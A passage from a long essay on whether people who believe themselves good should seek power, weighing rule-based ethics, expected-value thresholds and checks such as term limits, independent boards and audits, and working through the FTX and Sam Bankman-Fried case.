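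R. M. Hare tried to solve this by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, as the profile *Richard Hare* explains, people follow principles for daily life, such as not stealing. At the critical level, they work out what those principles should be. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could think critically all the time. People can't, so they also need good habits. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI has the same role as Hare's archangel.

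Hare, who lectured on conflicts between duties in *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978), thought people should stop relying on their habits and move up to the critical level when their rules conflict or when no rule covers the case. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to think critically very often. Dana, for example, has promised one clinic a new roof, but the same money would pay for vaccines in another, so her duty to keep promises conflicts with her duty to save lives. If every such conflict allows her to calculate, she will spend much of her time calculating, often about things in which she has an interest.

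The rule against cheating for power withstands this objection better than most rules do. Dana can obey several prohibitions at once by doing none of the things they forbid, and nobody has a duty to become head of a fund. She can also do her critical thinking in advance. If she wants an exception to the rule, she should propose it in a year when no post is vacant, to people who would be free to use the exception against her.

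### Whether it is irrational to keep the rule

J. J. C. Smart thought it irrational to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. He calls this "rule worship" in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. If the rule exists for its results, and Dana can get better results by breaking it, it is hard to see what reason she has to keep it.

She can answer that she doesn't know which cases those are. Suppose that on ten occasions it seems to her that cheating would do more good. On three of them she is right, and cheating would do 10 units of good each time. On the other seven it would do 30 units of harm each time. If she trusts her judgement every time, she does 30 units of good and 210 of harm, so she does better by keeping the rule. Smart would be right if she could tell the three occasions from the seven, but they look the same to her.

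Some people may be able to tell that they would use power well. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers someone who can correctly foresee that killing a bad elected leader would lead to an orderly succession by a better one. He gives two reasons for this person to hold back. First, far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, so the forecaster should suspect that he is deluded. Second, even if he isn't, the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refuse to act on such forecasts, because there will always be someone with a gun who thinks the country would be better off without its leader. The second reason would apply to Dana even if she were as good as she thinks she is.

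Alexander finds it harder to say when a rule stops binding because other people break it. Ukraine can't be expected to abolish its army just because the world would be better if every country did. But he doesn't think he may spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, even though plenty of people online do. His best attempt is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that your enemy would take advantage of your cooperation. He admits that he can't say how much you have to be losing before the exception applies, and that some people will be eager to declare a norm dead.

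If the rival is lying to the founder, Dana may feel that she can't compete while staying honest. She can usually tell the founder what she knows and let the founder check it, which removes much of the disadvantage without a second lie. She may still lose, and that would be a real drawback of following the rule.

### The complaint that the rule ends arguments

*Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche*, an October 2025 LessWrong essay, criticizes how people use Yudkowsky's reasoning. The essay reconstructs that reasoning in three steps. First, humans will always find justifications for breaking moral rules. Second, you should therefore assume that any justification you come up with is a product of bad reasoning. Third, since breaking the rule will do harm and the benefits are probably imaginary, you shouldn't break it. On this reading, no argument for breaking a rule could ever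 succeed, and people can dismiss one by calling it "naive consequentialism" without looking at it.

The essay objects that people have biases in both directions. Its example is someone who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and can't get the public to listen. A friend convinces him that the best way to slow AI down is to publish alarming articles about how much water and electricity it uses. He doesn't find the articles' arguments persuasive, and he takes great pride in being truthful. It would be odd to say that he must be biased in favour of the plan, since he has little to gain from it and could lose his whole image of himself. Other people will also judge him more harshly for breaking a rule than for keeping it.

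This is a good point, and Yudkowsky already concedes, in his case of creatures who dare not breathe, that the right rule depends on which way the bias runs. The example of the writer is less convincing, because he would gain influence over policy and his readers would lose the chance to decide for reasons that he himself believes. If they found out, they would also have grounds to ignore his sincere warnings.

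The essay accepts that people should distrust their own wish for power, for example if they planned to assassinate the president and take his place. Dana's case is closer to this one than to the articles, because she would end up in charge. But if she has always prided herself on her modesty, she could be biased towards refusing, like the conscientious candidates who withdrew in the earlier example. Whichever way she is biased, replying "That's naive consequentialism" doesn't settle the matter. Someone still has to ask what she stands to gain and lose, and how she has gone wrong before.

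### How much evidence an honest offer needs

For offers that involve no cheating, Dana needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose taking power, compared with refusing it, does 10 units of good if she is right about herself and 30 units of harm if she is wrong. The harm is larger because a bad manager can wreck clinics that took decades to build. If *p* is the probability that she is right, the expected result is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75 per cent. In general, the probability has to be higher than the possible harm divided by the sum of the harm and the gain.

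| Probability that she is right | Expected result of taking power |
|---|---|
| 40% | −14 |
| 50% | −10 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 90% | +6 |

Suppose Dana feels 90 per cent sure, which seems to clear the bar easily, but people who feel that sure in such cases are right only half the time. Her true probability is then 50 per cent, and the expected result is −10 instead of +6. An error of 40 points is large but plausible, since the students in the daffodil experiment overestimated their own generosity by the same amount.

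Dana can't solve this by demanding more confidence of herself. If people who feel 99 per cent sure are also right only half the time, a 99 per cent threshold admits people who are no better than the rest and perhaps more stubborn. She needs evidence other than her own confidence. In the earlier Bayes calculation, one checked record of sacrifice raised Dana's probability to 40 per cent, which is far too low here, and a second, independent record raised it to 80 per cent, for an expected result of +2.

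The policies give very different results when many people follow them. Suppose 100 people each feel 90 per cent sure that they are suitable, and 50 of them are right. If they all act, they do 500 units of good and 1,500 of harm, a net loss of 1,000. If they all refuse, the result is zero. If they act only after passing an outside check, which 40 of the suitable people and 5 of the unsuitable ones pass, they do 400 units of good and 150 of harm, a net gain of 250. The check is unfair to the ten suitable people it turns away and to the patients they would have helped, but it still gives a better result than the other two policies.

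The bar depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If nobody could remove Dana once she was in charge, the harm from a mistake might be 90 instead of 30, and she would need to be more than 90 per cent likely to be right. This is also a reason to treat cheating and force separately. People who get power by deceiving or overpowering others have usually disabled anyone who might have corrected them. If that raised the harm from a mistake to 990, the bar would be 99 per cent. Dana could not realistically collect enough evidence about herself to reach it, so a flat rule against taking power in these ways would be simpler and safer.

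The worse the rival who would take power if Dana refuses, the less sure she needs to be that she is right. If he would do 10 units of harm on average, Dana improves matters by 20 when she is right and makes them worse by 20 when she is wrong, so she needs only a 50 per cent chance of being right. This gives her a motive to exaggerate how bad he is, so her estimate of him needs outside evidence as much as her estimate of herself does.

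High stakes alone don't change the bar. In the formula, multiplying both the gain and the harm by a million leaves it at 75 per cent. Someone who says "too much is at stake for me to hold back" has counted only the gain. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether his rule would hold if an astronomical number of lives depended on breaking it, and another answered that it would then be even more important not to trust corrupted judgement. That answer goes further than the formula, but it is reasonable if large stakes also make people's estimates less reliable.

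All these figures are guesses, and Dana could choose ones that give the answer she wants. She should ask someone else to estimate the harm, preferably a person who would suffer it.

### Limiting how hard one maximises

Even if the calculation is accurate, the argument from one's own goodness has no natural stopping point. If the fund passes the test, Dana can apply it to the government post, and then to whatever she might get next. Holden Karnofsky, who took the seat on OpenAI's board, questioned the habit of maximising. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he says he used to think nobody could sensibly object to doing as much good as possible. He changed his mind because maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it. He argues that this is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing, and that effective altruists can't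 define or measure "good" and disagree deeply about what it is.

He describes what the movement would be like if its members followed its core ideas without reservation. Some members think a future with more people would be better and others think it would be worse, and the two groups would treat each other as enemies. It is also unclear whether a utilitarian should keep an inconvenient promise, or whether one should exaggerate to help a good charity. Even if 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians decided to be honest, the other 20 per cent would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest. Honesty is also less beneficial when fewer people practise it, so some of the 80 per cent might then reconsider. Members would probably be worse friends too, since they would help a friend only when they calculated that it would do the most good.

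Karnofsky partly agreed that someone who maximised correctly would foresee all this and be honest and kind, but he doubted that anyone could make the case strongly enough to convince everybody. Even a sound goal can do damage when it spreads widely, because many of those who adopt it will pursue it badly. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with mixed values. They took unusual jobs and gave unusual amounts, but otherwise lived much as they would have anyway.

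A commenter disagreed with him, arguing that the movement was more likely to forget what was valuable about maximising than to overdo it, because people want to be liked, enjoy ordinary life, grew up with ordinary morality and don't want to embarrass their friends. This is plausible for most members, but less so for anyone who controls a great deal of money, because people who want grants from her have little reason to tell her that she is going too far.

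After FTX collapsed that November, Karnofsky wrote that he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring, and that he wasn't sure how to reduce them. He thought the most promising approach was probably to argue against "hard-core utilitarianism" on its merits, since effective altruists wouldn't change their values just because somebody told them to.

Moderation is a vague policy for Dana. She can't tell from it whether $100 million a year is moderate, and applying it takes the good sense that she is trying to test. But it can stop her from treating every further office as something she owes the world. She could decide now that the fund is the most she will seek for ten years, even if she later calculates that taking the government post would be better. She would give up whatever good she would really have done there, and she should expect that loss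 to look large when the post comes up.

Suppose Dana has told the founder the truth, has one checked record of sacrifice and is about 40 per cent likely to be right about herself. That is below the 75 per cent threshold, and even below the 50 per cent that would be enough if the rival were as bad as she fears. Before answering the founder's offer, Dana should ask for time to find out whether people from a different job, who owe her nothing, would say the same about her.

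## Setting up checks that do not rely on your goodness

Suppose the people from Dana's other job speak well of her, and the chance that she is right about herself rises to 80 per cent. That still leaves a 20 per cent chance that the fund will have a bad manager. Even if she is a good one, she will eventually retire or die, and somebody else will control the $100 million a year. So she should set up the fund to survive a bad manager, whether that is her or her successor.

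### Building more than you can protect

Oliver Habryka's *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* opens with three invented stories. In the first, a king governs so wisely that people in nearby kingdoms revolt and join him. His kingdom gets better at resisting foreign enemies but not its own nobles. A noble poisons him, and a tyrant ends up ruling under a flag with the wise king's portrait on it.

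In the next story, a scientist makes a breakthrough, and researchers flood into her field to publish flashy results on easier, related problems. She dislikes conflict and doesn't think it is her job to stop them, and twenty years later the hard problems remain unsolved. In the last story, an advocate gets the worst discrimination against a group outlawed, and her movement then turns to leaders with more extreme views. She endorses them in public while disagreeing in private. Ten years later, the movement is doing more harm than the problem she founded it to solve.

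These founders all stay good. People who join a small, poor cause have little to gain from it, but once it succeeds, it attracts people who want what the founder has built. We can therefore infer little from Dana's goodness about whoever will want the fund after her. Habryka has a similar worry about Singapore, where income per person grew thirtyfold in thirty years under Lee Kuan Yew. The country kept thriving under Lee's son, but Habryka doubts it can count on a third good generation of leaders.

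He accepts that people sometimes have to pool power, since one company that owns a lake may get more fish out of it than twenty companies that each pollute it. But he says anyone who plans to concentrate power should think seriously about whether they can protect it "from corruption and adversaries", and that it isn't enough to answer that the people in charge will stay on the right path because they are good. He is just as doubtful about billionaires who plan to hire people to run their foundations, which is roughly what the founder is about to do with Dana.

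One reader correctly pointed out that the invented stories all make you wish the founder had never started, but the real cases are less clear. Rome declined after Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus, but the long peace before that had improved many people's lives, and nobody knows what they would have had instead. Singapore would have to lose nearly everything to end up where it began. If Dana's fund saves 1,000 lives a year for twenty years and then collapses, it has still saved 20,000 people. The harm would outweigh that only if the collapse did enormous damage or the fund had driven away other donors who would have carried on.

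Habryka fears something like this about his own community, which works on AI safety and effective altruism. When he talks of quitting, his friends compare what the community has built with nothing, while he compares it with separate small groups that would achieve less but wouldn't all fail together.

Another reader thought feedback mattered more than defence. Everyone gets some things wrong, so leaders above all need to find out what is going wrong and change it. If an organisation stops accepting criticism, it has very likely gone bad already. I think this point matters more for Dana, because nobody can correct her if nobody can take the fund away from her.

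Another objection was that no leader believes he is concentrating too much power, since each thinks he is taking only what the greater good requires. Advice to think hard about whether they are taking too much will therefore mostly influence people who already doubt themselves. Dana needs checks that will still work when she feels sure they are unnecessary.

### What Washington gave up

Habryka cites George Washington as someone who got this right. In December 1783, after winning the War of Independence, Washington gave up his command of the army before Congress in Annapolis (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *George Washington Surrenders His Commission to Congress, 23 December 1783*, 2025). He later served two terms as president and declined to run for a third. One of Habryka's readers pointed out that this gave the country practice in transferring power. It also meant that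 when Washington died, he left no lifelong office for a worse man to inherit.

Habryka repeats the story that King George III called Washington "the greatest man in the world" on hearing that Washington had stepped down as president. The Library of Congress' *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"?* (2022) traces the story to Benjamin West, an American painter at the king's court, who gave two versions. In 1797 he told the American ambassador that the king had praised Washington for declining a third term, and had said nothing to him about Washington leaving the army. In 1799 he told a fellow artist that the conversation took place in 1782, when the king said Washington would be the greatest man in the world if he went home after the war. West may have merged several conversations. The king probably said something like this, but Washington's resignations are well documented and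 would be just as impressive if the king hadn't praised them.

The case has a bigger weakness as a model for Dana, because nothing forced Washington to leave the presidency. He even argued against term limits for presidents in *Letter from George Washington to Marquis de LaFayette (1788)*. He thought there was not "the least danger" that a president could keep himself in office by intrigue unless the whole country had become corrupt. He also saw no reason to give up the services of a man everyone thought most capable in "some great emergency". He became president the next year, although he had written in the same letter that he wanted only to live and die an honest man on his own farm.

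Washington did retire, as he said he would, but an ambitious man could have written the same letter. The United States had no legal limit on the number of terms a president could serve until 1951, and until then it relied on later presidents to follow his example. Washington also went home to an estate where he held people in slavery, so giving up one kind of power doesn't show what someone will do with another.

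### Six checks and how to argue them away

In the earlier calculation, with 10 units of good at stake against 30 of harm, Dana needed a 75 per cent chance of being right about herself. Suppose checks let other people stop her early, which cuts the harm to 5, but also take up some of her time, which cuts the good to 9. She would then need only a 36 per cent chance. The checks raise the expected result from −14 to +0.6 if her chance is 40 per cent, and from +2 to +6.2 if it is 80 per cent. With these figures, she would do better without the checks only if she were more than 96 per cent likely to be right.

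The table lists six checks she could propose. Each excuse in the last column is sometimes true, which is why a sincere person can believe it.

| Check | Failure it catches | How Dana might argue it away |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term | She gets worse slowly, or stays because she likes the job | "We are halfway through a vaccination campaign" |
| Removal by people she did not choose | She is bad at the job and can't see it | "They don't understand the work" |
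| An outside audit | The money or the results are not what she reports | "That fee would pay for 10,000 vaccines" |
| A narrow purpose | The fund drifts into work that she has never shown she can do | "Bad housing makes children ill, so housing is health" |
| Separate consent for each new venture | She uses trust she earned in one job to take another | "They would agree if they had time to study it" |
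| Published reasons | She reasons badly, or favours her friends | "It would embarrass the clinics we turned down" |

#### Fixed terms

The experience of presidents shows how such limits fail. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* traces 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. None openly ignored the constitution. Two-thirds tried to amend it. Others brought in a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count, got judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or looked for a successor they could control.

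Dana could do most of these things without feeling she had cheated. She could merge the fund with another charity and restart her term, or hand the fund to a deputy who calls her before every decision.

About a third of the presidents who tried to stay in office failed, usually because of widespread popular resistance. Only Colombia's court stopped an attempt, and courts played a part in 30 per cent of the successful ones. So Dana shouldn't count on the fund's lawyers to hold her to a date. She should announce it to the clinics and the staff when she starts, so that many people will notice if she moves it.

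Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return later. Their rivals can also grow stronger while they are out of office. Dana might find it easier to leave after five years if she could apply again five years later, and by then another manager would have seen the books.

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* describes a term limit as a commitment that restricts a country's ability to keep a popular leader. Such a limit will sometimes remove a good leader, as Washington feared. Dana can allow for emergencies, as long as someone else decides whether there is one and can extend her term by only a few months.

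#### Removal by people she did not choose

The founder has offered Dana the right to pick the board, and she should turn this part of the offer down. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47 per cent of a company's directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Where this share was higher, chief executives were less likely to be dismissed for poor results. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between boards, weakened the link between poor results and dismissal by about two-thirds. Chief executives with a higher share of such directors were also paid more, but their pay did not depend more on results.

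Many of these directors were legally independent, with no business ties to the company, but they behaved as though they weren't. Closer monitoring was associated instead with independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive arrived. The study counted any departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal, which is only a guess. Also, unlike charities, companies have a share price that shows how they are doing. If anything, the lack of one makes Dana's board more important, since fewer people would notice if she did badly.

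*Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reports the defence that friendly directors shield managers from pressure for quick results and so let them plan for the long term. Dana could sincerely make the same argument about vaccination programmes that take years to show results. But that is a reason to judge her over a longer period, which she can ask for without choosing the judges.

If she also fills each vacancy, she will have picked the whole board within ten years, even though she picked none of the original directors. The clinics and former patients could fill some of the seats instead. Several AI companies have tried special boards and trusts for similar reasons.

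#### Outside audits

An auditor has little reason to be honest if the person he audits chooses and pays him. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

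The threat of an audit can also change what people do. *Monitoring Corruption* describes an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's reported spending. The usual chance of a government audit was 4 per cent. Telling villages that an audit was certain reduced the share of money that went missing by about 8 percentage points. The savings more than justified the cost of the audits, which is a fair answer to Dana's excuse about the 10,000 vaccines.

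An honest manager can pass a financial audit while her programmes achieve nothing. So the auditor should also check results, as the outside surveys did for GiveWell's chlorine dispensers.

#### Purpose, consent and reasons

The other three checks depend more on how Dana words them. An outsider can tell when she has broken a charter that limits the fund to "childhood vaccination in these twelve districts", whereas one that just says "health" lets her pay for almost anything. But people can get around a narrow purpose by redefining its terms. One of Habryka's readers praised Wikipedia for relying on outside sources, which keeps it from taking on more than it can defend. Other readers complained that a change in which sources count as reliable had since tilted the site politically. Somebody other than Dana should therefore decide what "vaccination" covers.

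Separate consent stops her from treating the fund as proof that she should also have the government post. It works only if people can refuse safely. A clinic that gets half its budget from her can't easily refuse in front of her, so a secret ballot would help. She should also seek consent for a whole venture at once. Otherwise she could get a hospital approved in parts, first a car park, then a waiting room, then some wards, with each step seeming to follow from the one before.

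If Dana publishes her reasons, people who know more than she does can find her mistakes. One of Habryka's readers went further and proposed requiring anyone in an important position to debate people who hold the main opposing views. Dana is most likely to fail here by publishing the reasons that sound best instead of the ones that persuaded her. She could reduce this risk by writing down her reasons before each decision and giving the board a dated copy.

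Making her explain herself in public won't catch much if nobody checks the facts. The Indonesian experiment also tested this. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, ordinary villagers received invitations to meetings where officials accounted for the project, and in half of these villages they could also fill in anonymous comment forms. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, probably because villagers knew whether they had been paid but couldn't tell how much gravel was under the road. Patients likewise know whether the nurse turned up, but not whether the fund overpaid for the vaccine.

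### What an outsider can tell

The founder and the clinics can't see into Dana's mind. An impostor would say just as warmly that he wants the fund in order to help patients, so they learn nothing about her motives when she says it.

A signal is useful to outsiders only if sending it is worse for an untrustworthy person than for a trustworthy one. Suppose a founder is choosing between a trustworthy candidate and an impostor to run a fund, and control of it is worth 10 units to each. If she asks them both to give 3 units of their own money to charity first, both will do it, and she will learn nothing. If she instead insists on an auditor they don't choose and a board that can dismiss them, the trustworthy candidate might lose 2 units in time and irritation. The impostor might lose 12, because he wanted the fund for what he could take out of it and the auditor would probably catch him. That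 is more than control is worth to him, so he withdraws and the trustworthy candidate stays.

Someone who is sincere but wrong about himself will stay too, because he expects to pass. No signal of this kind can keep him out, but the board can dismiss him once his results come in. Accepting real checks is therefore better evidence than a large gift, because it discourages impostors at the start and limits the harm that a sincere person can do later. It also gives a group some of the legitimacy that Ngo recommended, since outsiders can see who can overrule the group even when they can't see its motives.

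Groups often rely on signals that are much easier to fake. Hoffman complained that effective altruists recognised one another by phrases that anybody could copy, instead of by standards of behaviour. When they found an organisation doing important work, he wrote, they would suggest getting an effective altruist into it, and their main evidence that someone was an effective altruist was his own claim to be one. Hoffman gave the example of a promoter who, by his account, repeated the movement's language while misrepresenting his own success, and said members were slow to recognise the man as a problem. Readers disputed this. One had seen people distrust the man from early on, and another saw no evidence that he had tried to exploit the movement. But Hoffman's general point doesn't depend on the example, because an impostor can quickly learn to use phrases like "counterfactual impact".

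Outsiders could look for people whom power is unlikely to corrupt. On the effective altruists' online forum, one writer estimated that 90 per cent of people in the movement, or of technology bosses sympathetic to AI safety, were good. Even if that is right, a group of ten such leaders probably includes at least one who is not good. Another writer replied that calling people good was no use, because humans tend to seek power and deceive themselves about why.

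Another participant thought power corrupts some people much more easily than others, though everyone probably has a limit. In his view, the least corruptible leaders shape the incentives around them early, so that their organisation rewards the qualities they don't want to lose. He guessed that about a quarter of leaders in the movement were like this, and fewer in its most ambitious organisations. But he called this an off-the-cuff answer, and he couldn't name an ambitious leader he was confident about.

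He also explained why such people are hard to spot. A good leader needs enough self-belief to attempt something exceptional without being a narcissist, and has to stay calm under pressure without being cold. She should be humble, but humble people tend to be agreeable and anxious, which makes it harder to run an ambitious organisation. From outside, someone with the right mix of these traits can look much like someone without it. Often nobody selects leaders. They arrive with a plan and gather followers, most of whom pay little attention to who is leading them.

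I doubt that outsiders can judge such a mixture of traits reliably, but they can see whether a leader set up checks on herself before anyone demanded them. Ambitious people will learn to imitate this too, for instance by appointing a board of friends and calling it independent. So the clinics should ask Dana who last overruled her on something she cared about, then ask that person what happened to them afterwards.

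## Two cases worked through: FTX and the AI companies

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was getting rich to give the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. He controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrencies for profit. FTX, which started in 2019, was an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrencies, trading $10 to $15 billion a day by 2022. Alameda was FTX's largest customer. Both companies filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, when FTX could not give its customers their money back.

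### His record before he was rich

The early evidence that Bankman-Fried was good was stronger than anything Dana has. In *Samuel Bankman-Fried's Sentencing Memorandum*, his lawyers Mukasey, Young and colleagues (2024) quote a letter recalling that he gave most of his earnings to charity while he was an intern at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2016, three years before FTX existed, he took the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of his income. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentioned the pledge and said that he slept on a beanbag at the office and still lived with roommates.

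Giving away most of a salary is a sacrifice that other people can check. But in the invented example, such a record raised the chance that Dana was suitable to only 40 per cent. Bankman-Fried had shown that he would give up his own money, but he had not yet had a chance to show how he would treat other people's money, which matters more for someone running an exchange.

Bankman-Fried's simple habits were weaker evidence than his donations, because someone who wants influence more than comfort can happily live simply. His lawyers cite his basic car and ragged T-shirts to show that he wasn't greedy. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum*, by the prosecutors Williams, Kudla and colleagues (2024), points to more than $100 million of property in the Bahamas, including a $30 million penthouse for himself and his friends, and to more than $100 million in political donations.

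### Double or nothing

In January 2022, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Cowen, 2022), Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth would appear somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything would disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first checked that the second Earth would be a real addition, and was then willing to play over and over, according to Fortune (2022). After the judge sentenced Bankman-Fried, Cowen (2024) reprinted the passage about risk neutrality in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

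Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so playing another round always raises the expected number by 2 per cent. After ten rounds it has risen by about 22 per cent. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. Someone who maximises the expected total never has a reason to stop, so he will almost certainly destroy everything.

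Bankman-Fried seems to have meant what he said about this thought experiment. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he said he would happily flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. He also applied the idea to money, writing on Twitter that the world's problems cost trillions, so a donor should have essentially no aversion to risk "on the scale of thousands or millions". He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among both the most and the least successful. According to Fortune (2024), the forecaster Nate Silver recalls him saying that anyone unwilling to risk ruining their own life was "a wimp".

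Part of this reasoning is sound. A second million dollars does much less for someone who spends it on herself than the first did, but it may buy almost as many bed nets. So an altruist can reasonably take more risk with a donation than with her own savings. The argument gets weaker as the sums grow. Suppose a donor can have $1 billion for certain or a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. But if good projects start to run out, and $15 billion does only nine times as much good as $1 billion, the gamble does less good on average than the certain sum. Charities that had hired staff because they expected grants would also suffer if the money vanished.

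Bankman-Fried was also gambling with other people's money. A customer who kept $10,000 on FTX bore the loss if the bets failed, but would have got no share of the profit if they succeeded. A calculation of the total good leaves out who bears the losses and who gets the profits, which is one of the dangers Karnofsky saw in maximising.

### The customers' money

Under FTX's terms of service, customers' assets did not belong to FTX and could not be lent to it. Williams and colleagues describe two ways the money reached Alameda anyway. FTX told customers to deposit money into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Bankman-Fried also had his colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could run a negative balance, with a credit line of $65 billion. The exchange automatically closed other customers' positions when their debts outgrew their collateral, but it exempted Alameda.

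His colleagues warned him several times, according to the prosecutors' account of the trial. Nishad Singh, in the table, was FTX's head of engineering.

| When | What he learned | What he did next |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Ellison said they would have to borrow from FTX to buy back a rival exchange's shares in it | Bought them, partly with customers' deposits |
| Autumn 2021 | Ellison's analysis showed that in a downturn Alameda could repay its lenders only with customers' money | Put billions more into new investments |
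| June 2022 | A spreadsheet showed Alameda borrowing $13 billion of customers' money | Told Ellison to repay the lenders, mostly with customers' money |
| September 2022 | Singh said Alameda couldn't repay FTX, and asked him to stop spending | Moved or spent over $300 million more within a month |

Much of this evidence comes from Ellison, Singh and a third colleague, Gary Wang, who had all agreed to cooperate with the prosecutors and so had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. But some of it is in his own words. On about 6 November 2022 he wrote in an internal document that FTX could cover only about a third of its customers' remaining assets. The next day he told the public, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine."

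In November 2023 a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, and an appeal court upheld the conviction on 12 June. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, though White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, notes that he chose a kind that takes effect only after he has served his sentence.

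### What the tests would have caught

It is hard to find a point at which power changed Bankman-Fried. Prosecutors say customers' deposits were unsafe at FTX from the start. This fits better with the idea that power reveals character than with the idea that it slowly corrupts people. But the sums grew, and he overruled more and more objections. His power also affected the people under him. Ellison testified that working for him made her more willing to lie and steal. Silver met him in the Bahamas a month after the bankruptcy and found him imagining that FTX would restart with him in a central role.

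Bankman-Fried's way of measuring results was badly flawed. He testified that he had thought customers were safe because Alameda owned about $10 billion more than it owed. Yet Ellison had told him a year earlier that, without certain cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, Alameda owed $2.7 billion more than it owned. Those cryptocurrencies were valuable partly because people trusted FTX, so when customers started to withdraw their money, the assets meant to repay them lost value too. Hoffman made a similar complaint about charities that count the money people entrust to them as one of their results.

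Some of Bankman-Fried's investments later did very well, and his lawyers argued that customers might lose nothing in the end. White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence for paying his victims back. The comparison also applies outside the law, because a lucky bet doesn't show that Bankman-Fried judged well when he made it, and many customers needed the money in 2022.

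The claim that someone worse would take the power hardly applies to the deposits. If Bankman-Fried had not taken them, the customers would have kept their money. To justify taking it, he needed Hoffman's other argument, in which Bob takes Alice's money because he will spend it better. Prosecutors attribute almost exactly this belief to him.

A rule against deceiving people to get control of their money would have stopped Bankman-Fried at the first transfer, whatever his motives were. The law already contains such a rule. Judge Kaplan told the jury that if Bankman-Fried meant to deceive his customers and deprive them of their money, even temporarily, "no amount of honest belief" that they would benefit could excuse him. The appeal court agreed in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Parker. The Supreme Court had held in 2025 that someone can commit fraud without wanting the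 victim to lose money.

Almost nobody at FTX was in a position to stop Bankman-Fried. He controlled both FTX and Alameda, and he testified that FTX had no risk management team. The colleagues who objected worked for him. When he asked FTX's chief lawyer for legal justifications, the lawyer told him that the facts didn't support any. Several investors asked whether Alameda got special treatment, but they asked Bankman-Fried and his staff, who said no.

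### Sincere, dishonest or both

On one reading, Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist whose reasoning went wrong. He wanted to prevent pandemics and help the poor, thought in expected values, and talked himself into using customers' money, which he expected to pay back. His early donations support this reading. His public statements about the bets he would take support it less. He made them months before the collapse, but prosecutors say he had already used customers' money by then.

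On another reading, Bankman-Fried committed an ordinary fraud and used morality as cover. After the collapse he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that the ethics was mostly a "front". Judge Kaplan concluded that Bankman-Fried's campaign for better regulation of cryptocurrency was an act, and that he gave to politicians to gain influence for himself. Kaplan also found that he had lied under oath at least three times about what he knew and when, so his own account of his motives is very weak evidence.

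Bankman-Fried had often said that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, but he told Piper in their messages that this had been a public relations answer. He may have meant that he didn't care about ethics, or he may have been hiding a sincere belief that the end justifies the means, which would be less damning, or damning in a different way.

The prosecutors called Sam Bankman-Fried greedy, but they also wrote that he gave himself control of billions of dollars of other people's money because he "believed in the virtue of his own power". They asked for a sentence of 40 to 50 years partly because someone who thinks this way might do it again if he calculated that the benefits outweighed the harms. It seems most likely that he had both motives, since a person can want to save the world and also enjoy owning the company that will do it, and each motive would have made the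 other harder for him to notice.

We can't tell from the evidence how much each motive contributed. The jury found that Bankman-Fried meant to deceive people, which rules out his claim that he merely managed the companies badly, but it didn't have to decide why he did it. One case also can't show that earning to give makes people dishonest. We would need to know how many other people set out to get rich for charity, and how many of them stole.

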